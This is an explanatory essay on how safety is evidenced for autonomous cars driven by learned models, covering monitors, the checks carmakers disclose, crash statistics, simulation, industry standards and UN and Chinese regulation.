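A crash is far worse than a restart, which justifies more false alarms for each one prevented, but dangerous plans should also be far rarer than failed robot runs. Suppose one plan in ten million would cause a crash (about one every 280 hours, at ten plans a second), the monitor prevents 80% of these crashes, and preventing one is worth 10,000 needless interventions. The break-even false-alarm rate $f^*$ is then 0.08%. The best monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* flagged 20% of safe paths, about 250 times that rate. Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, however, so the rate in ordinary traffic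 may well be lower.

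## What carmakers and regulators accept as evidence

Cars driven by learned models already carry passengers on public roads, although no manufacturer has published a proof that such a car is stable or stays within its limits. Carmakers and regulators instead rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence usually includes test results, miles driven and audits of how the company works. Some cars also have separate software that checks the learned model.

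The amount of evidence required for a car depends on who is responsible for driving. The engineering body SAE grades automation by level. At level 2, a person supervises the car at all times. At level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions but may require the person to take over. At level 4, it never needs anyone to take over.

### What NVIDIA, Waymo and Tesla disclose about limits

NVIDIA sells computers and driving software to carmakers and groups its safety products under the name Halos. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the best-known production car using NVIDIA's technology, has two driving systems side by side. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes them as an end-to-end learned driver and a "parallel classical safety stack" that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes surrounding the AI models with deterministic,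 rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. NVIDIA also states in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Alpamayo comes with "independent safety checks".

Like the Simplex design, this is the right kind of architecture for a guarantee. But NVIDIA's descriptions don't give the limits the classical stack enforces, or the rule for deciding which system controls the car when the two disagree. Those details matter because a badly chosen threshold can trigger braking too late, as with the time-to-collision monitor at motorway speed.

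Redundancy also helps less than it seems if both systems fail in the same conditions. Suppose the learned driver produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours, and the classical stack misses one in 1,000 of those plans. If the failures are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose 1% of the dangerous plans occur in low sun, where the classical stack misses half of them. One then gets through about every 167,000 hours, six times as often. NVIDIA's cars combine several types of sensor, which should reduce shared failures, but the company hasn't published how often they happen.

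*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current design of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. A large learned model generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks them before the car follows them. The model also outputs objects and road layout explicitly, so the layer can check trajectories against them. This resembles the online verification developed in Munich, which also needs a list of objects. Waymo doesn't disclose which properties the layer checks, what assumptions it uses about other road users or how often it rejects a plan, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforces anything like a safe set.

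Tesla gives the network the most freedom. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said in October 2025 that a single network takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs the next driving action. The network can also produce intermediate results, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene, that help engineers understand its behaviour. His account doesn't mention a separate component that checks the network's commands against a stated limit.

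| Company | Published description of the check on the learned driver | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Parallel classical stack; rule-based functions such as emergency braking | Numerical limits; rule for choosing between the stacks |
| Waymo | Onboard layer that checks each learned trajectory | Properties checked; assumptions; rejection rate |
| Tesla | None for the end-to-end network | Whether any separate limit applies to its commands |

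The companies may well have good internal reasons for confidence, and they keep some details secret because publishing them, exact braking thresholds for example, would help competitors. But an outsider can't check a guarantee without knowing its assumptions.

### Why driving experience counts

The best argument for judging a car by its driving record is that nobody can list every hazard in advance. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle, which a driver can go through or avoid by moving briefly into the oncoming lane. The better choice depends on the water's depth, the view ahead and the traffic. It is hard to write a rule for this, and there are thousands of such situations. Driving on real roads exposes a car to all hazards, as often as they really occur, whereas a proof covers only those in its specification. The car's crash record also includes crashes caused by programming errors,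 worn parts and interactions that no one thought to model.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare hazard, and each causes one crash per 100 million hours of driving. Together they cause one crash every 100,000 hours. A team writes a specification that covers 900 of them and proves that the car handles those 900. The other 100 still cause one crash every million hours. The proof would not reveal this, but a driving record would, because it measures the total crash rate without anyone having to name the causes.

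The same example shows why fixing the causes of recorded crashes is a slow way to make a car safer. In its first million hours, a fleet without the proof has about ten crashes, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing the cause of every one would remove only about 1% of the risk. A hard limit can do better because it doesn't depend on what the hazard is. If a car always keeps enough room to stop before any solid object, it is protected from a fallen sofa as well as a parked lorry, as long as its sensors detect them.

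So experience is needed to find out what a specification has missed, and the practical problem is how much experience it takes.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call this rate $\lambda$, and assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To conclude with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no worse than $\lambda$, a death-free record has to be so long that a car with exactly that rate would achieve it only 5% of the time:

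$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad n=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the required distance. If one death occurs during that driving, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that a car is 20% better than human drivers, and not just no worse.

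The human average is also a lenient standard. It includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, so a taxi fleet on city streets could beat it without being safer than a sober driver on the same streets. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, put the human rate at one death per 1 million to 10 million hours, depending on the region, and note that developers often aim for a rate ten times lower to allow for impaired driving and other uncertainties. The target is then one death per 10 million to 100 million hours. Demonstrating a rate of one per 100 million with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours, or more than three years of continuous driving by 10,000 cars.

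### Waymo's crash record

Researchers can get results sooner by counting less severe crashes, which are more common. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) compares crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault, which avoids arguments about blame.

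This is the best evidence that any company has published for a driverless car, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average would have a better than even chance of recording none. Waymo's total had reached 127 million miles by September 2025. Even with no deaths in those miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the national rate.

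A low crash rate can also hide a clear breach of a rule. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American law forbids while children are getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases. Waymo reported no injuries, so the cases left no trace in the injury statistics. Yet the rule is one of the easier ones to write as a formula, and a monitor that detected the bus and its stop sign could have enforced it. (Detecting them reliably is the harder part.)

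### Why a software update weakens the evidence

A crash rate describes the software version that did the driving. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles without a death between one update and the next. Those miles show only that the death rate for that version is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human average. To count miles driven on earlier versions, the company has to assume that the update didn't make the car more dangerous, which is part of what it wants to show.

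The assumption is often reasonable. If an update changes only the route planner, most of the car's behaviour stays the same, and the company can check the common types of crash within weeks. The assumption is harder to defend for a VLA model because retraining can change all of its parameters. Retraining that improves how the model handles roadworks may also make it slightly worse at judging cyclists, and engineers could not detect this from a list of changed files.

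Changes in use have a similar effect. The 56.7 million miles were driven on ordinary streets, but Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025. Crashes at motorway speeds are rarer but more severe, so the record on ordinary streets doesn't predict them well.

When an update changes the network's weights, any proof about the network itself, like those for small Lyapunov controllers, no longer applies, and the verifier has to be run again. A proof about a filter or a trajectory check remains valid because it doesn't depend on the network's internals. A carmaker that updates its model every month therefore gains the most from proofs about the software around the model.

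### Halos and simulated miles

NVIDIA addresses the shortage of miles by recording real driving once and then simulating every new version on it. Topan and colleagues start with a requirement that sets a target and a confidence level. In one illustrative example, a supervised car crossing junctions without the protection of a traffic signal is allowed one traffic conflict every 20,000 hours that people generally couldn't control. By the calculation above, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without a failure, or about 95,000 hours with one failure.

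The recorded hours have to match how customers drive. A collection with too many motorway hours can't support a claim about city junctions. The developers then select the parts relevant to the requirement, here the junctions, and this can reduce the amount of simulation by orders of magnitude. The new version of the model drives through reconstructions of these scenes in a closed loop, as in AlpaSim. Software checks for collisions, and people review the cases it flags.

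To cover rare dangers, the software also changes the recordings, for example by making another car arrive earlier or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. These variants help find faults, but they don't count as ordinary driving hours when estimating a failure rate. If the car fails in 5 of 1,000 invented near-misses, its failure rate on the road depends on how often such near-misses happen, which can't be measured in the simulator. Topan and colleagues therefore base the statistical claims on real recordings and use the variants to test rare dangers.

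Simulation handles software updates well, because a company can rerun the same 60,000 hours for every version. But developers who fix each failure and test on the same recordings will gradually fit the software to them, so they need fresh recordings for the final test. Topan and colleagues list this overfitting among the problems to solve. The simulator may also be wrong. To measure its errors, NVIDIA repeats a real drive in simulation with the same software and sensor inputs, and looks for differences. This test is sensible, but it covers only the path the car drove. A closed-loop test also needs accurate simulated images when a new version takes a different path, and no recording exists to check those images against.

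The other tools also introduce errors. If the collision checker finds only 90% of the failures, a test that finds none must cover almost 67,000 hours instead of 60,000 to support the same claim. Topan and colleagues want every such error measured and included in the argument.

They call the result "statistical guarantees", but it only bounds how often the car fails, so it isn't a guarantee in the sense used for the controllers and filters above. Formal methods have a small role. When judging simulated drives, some of NVIDIA's analysis tools use reachable sets to determine which obstacles matter for a driving task, but Topan and colleagues don't describe them as a limit on the car.

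Meeting the example targets also wouldn't be enough to show that a car meets the overall goal. One target for a level 4 car allows one camera error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours. For the car to have at most one fatal crash in 100 million hours, at most one in 10,000 of these errors can be fatal, even if nothing else ever goes wrong. That could be true, since most errors last a moment and other sensors may correct them, but it needs its own evidence. A car can also have an acceptable average accident rate but an unacceptable pattern of accidents. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which a car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

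In October 2026 NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE, a framework that connects simulation, tests on real hardware, road trials and monitoring of customers' cars. Potter writes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that its purpose is to produce evidence that regulators can trace back to specific tests. This lets a regulator ask which scenarios support a claim and which software version was tested. None of the European projects Potter describes was yet running as a full commercial service, so there is no public record to check the framework's predictions against.

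### Two stationary Teslas

A crash record is useful to outsiders only if they can find out what happened. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes where they can't, each of which killed the Tesla's driver. On the evening of 6 October 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry struck it and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind.

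The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports Tesla filed with the American regulator. In both reports, Tesla confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged and gave the car's speed as zero. Citing confidential business information, it blacked out the description of events, the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended area of use.

The public record doesn't establish whether the system, the driver or a fault stopped each car. Under the American reporting rules, a system counts as engaged if it was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so an entry listing it as engaged doesn't show that it stopped the car. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether both cars ran the same software or whether a later update is relevant.

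The crashes show that a stationary car isn't always in a safe state, whatever the reason for the stop. Many of the fallbacks discussed earlier end with the car stopped. RSS would generally hold the driver behind responsible for a rear-end crash, and a check for collisions ahead wouldn't flag a car stopped in an empty lane. A specification for motorway driving needs a separate requirement for where the car may stop, such as on the hard shoulder, and what it should do if it can't get there.

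In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised driving system under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Other researchers therefore can't examine the review's assumptions or repeat its tests to judge how thorough it was.

### What the industry standards cover

Carmakers often cite certificates, each of which covers a different part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a software bug. NVIDIA explains that a level 2 car must detect a fault and return control to the driver, while a level 4 car must keep operating safely until it reaches a low-risk state. For the most critical functions, the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours.

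A driving network can also cause a crash when nothing has failed, for example by mistaking a pale lorry for the sky while the chips compute exactly what the parameters specify. ISO 21448 covers cases where the intended function itself isn't good enough. It requires developers to look for situations that trigger such mistakes and to show that the remaining risk is reasonable. In NVIDIA's example, failures to detect a pedestrian must be "sufficiently rare", which is a statistical requirement. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components, including their training data. The American standard UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, but doesn't prescribe a design or an acceptable crash rate.

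A certificate can cover less than people assume. NVIDIA's in-car operating system meets the strictest level of ISO 26262, so a carmaker can rely on it to run the driving model on time and to keep a crashed program from disturbing the brakes. The certificate doesn't cover the quality of the model's path. Similarly, the testing company TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's level 4 system against all three ISO standards, but according to Topan and colleagues, it assessed the safety management planning and the verification strategy. Good planning is necessary, but the evidence itself still has to be collected.

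### The UN rules

The UN's vehicle regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, though not in the United States. Regulation 157, the first for cars that drive themselves, covers lane keeping on motorways. It originally applied up to 60 kilometres per hour, and amendments raised the limit to 130 and added lane changes. Its official text contains something close to a formal specification. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

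$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The requirement applies if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

Multiplying by $v_{\text{rel}}$ turns the time into a distance, $0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}+v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$. This is how much the ego vehicle gains on the other car during a 0.35-second delay and then while braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle drives at 60 kilometres per hour and the other car at 40, the difference is 5.6 metres per second and the distance is about 4.5 metres. If a driver cuts in closer than that, the regulation doesn't require the system to prevent a crash.

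The regulation also sets a minimum following distance, which at 60 kilometres per hour is 1.6 seconds, or 27 metres. The cautious braking values in the earlier RSS example give a safe distance of almost 33 metres at that speed, so a car that braked that gently would need to stay further back than the regulation requires.

Regulation 157 models a competent human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. A crash that this driver would avoid counts as preventable. A developer therefore has a model of the other car, a requirement and stated assumptions, which are most of what a proof would need, but the regulation doesn't require a proof. Instead, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and has the car drive a selection of cut-ins and other manoeuvres on a test track and on the road. A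 car could pass all of these tests and still fail at a speed difference that nobody tested.

In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the text of a broader regulation that covers automated driving systems in general. Formulas are harder to write for every road and type of vehicle, so this text relies more on argument. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, and the authority checks the claims with tests. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars in use and report what goes wrong. The safety case could include a formal proof, but approval doesn't require one.

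Much of the evidence will come from simulation, so the rules also require manufacturers to justify their simulators. Topan and colleagues use the UN texts to organise this justification. For each claim, the manufacturer has to state what the simulator is for, document its data and staff, check the code, compare the output with real measurements, and decide whether the simulator is good enough to support the claim. A proof that relies on generated images, like the one for TaxiNet, would need much the same justification for its image generator.

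### China's mandatory standard

China published its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It excludes ordinary driver assistance, because China classifies only level 3 and above as automated driving. *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), a column on the Chinese portal Sina, summarises the requirements. The system must drive at least as well as a "competent and attentive" human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for passengers or other road users. The standard also specifies when and how the car must perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk.

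The manufacturer has to submit a safety case with a hazard analysis, a functional safety assessment, the conditions in which the system may operate, the system's responses to faults, test data and the design of its interaction with the user. The inspection covers the company's ability to manage safety, the safety case and the car's performance in confirmation tests. A formal proof is not among the required items but, as under the UN rules, a manufacturer could offer one to support a claim, for example that the car always keeps a safe following distance.

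The required level of safety is hard to demonstrate by driving. An attentive driver is safer than the average one, and if such a driver had half the average American death rate, a manufacturer would need about 550 million death-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its car was no worse. The standard also forbids companies from using customers' cars for testing, so they have to complete all verification before delivery. That protects customers from unfinished software, but it rules out the only fleets large enough to collect so many miles quickly. In practice, approval will have to depend on the safety case and a limited number of tests.

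Figures in the same column show how far current records are from such a demonstration. The robotaxi company Pony.ai has reached 500,000 hours of driverless operation, and its fleet in Shenzhen reportedly has about a tenth of the human accident rate. Even if nobody had died in those hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate would be one per 167,000 hours, while human drivers, by NVIDIA's estimate, cause one death per 1 million to 10 million hours. The carmaker XPeng reports that its second-generation VLA model reduced the collision rate by 16.2%. The column doesn't give the number of collisions or the distance driven, and a reduction of that size could be due to chance if there were few collisions.

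### A safety case for a VLA model

Regulators may ask for a safety case for a VLA model. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops one for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator, explains its actions and accepts instructions from a user. The paper concentrates on the instructions because they create risks that older driving systems don't have, such as a passenger telling the car to reverse into a pedestrian.

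They start with a hazard analysis that lists five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. For each situation, they ask what would happen if a function failed, and rate how severe the result would be, how likely it is and how well people could control it. They also add a list of safe instructions and their expected results, which the usual method leaves out. Without this list, a model could satisfy the analysis by refusing every instruction.

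The argument is a tree. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, splits into narrower claims, such as that the model rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. Each of these splits again by situation, for example into the claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions at a junction. The splitting continues until each claim is narrow enough to support with a piece of evidence. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues turn the two instruction branches into templates that other developers can fill in for their own models.

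The tree is useful while the evidence is still incomplete because it shows which claims lack support. A regulator who doubts the top claim can follow the branches down to the point of disagreement, which isn't possible with a single benchmark score.

The evidence at the bottom is thin, however. It comes from the system's existing documents and outputs, and the paper adds no large new test. The paper limits its top claim to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users who behave randomly. Real road users react to the car, and they make some mistakes far more often than others. The paper also gives no failure rate that would count as "sufficiently safe". It justifies accepting safe instructions partly on the grounds that the model would otherwise collect too many penalty points, which is a concern about the simulator's scoring. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues leave ambiguous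 or hostile instructions, conflicting perceptions and the handling of uncertainty to future work, although these are among the most likely ways for an instruction to cause harm.

Suppose a developer gives the model 300 dangerous instructions to reverse and it rejects them all. If they are a fair sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the model would obey fewer than 1% of such instructions. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests, and reversing is only one of nine situations. The test also has to cover what the model can perceive. A model with only a forward-facing camera couldn't see a child behind the car, so it might accept the instruction even if it understood the language.

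A developer could support the same branch with an enforced limit. A few lines of software could keep the car from reversing whenever a rear sensor detects something within the stopping distance, regardless of what the passenger requests or the model outputs. A proof that the software enforces this limit would be short. The safety case would then need evidence for the proof's assumptions, mainly that the sensor detects a small child and that the brakes work as specified. Engineers can test both without the VLA model.
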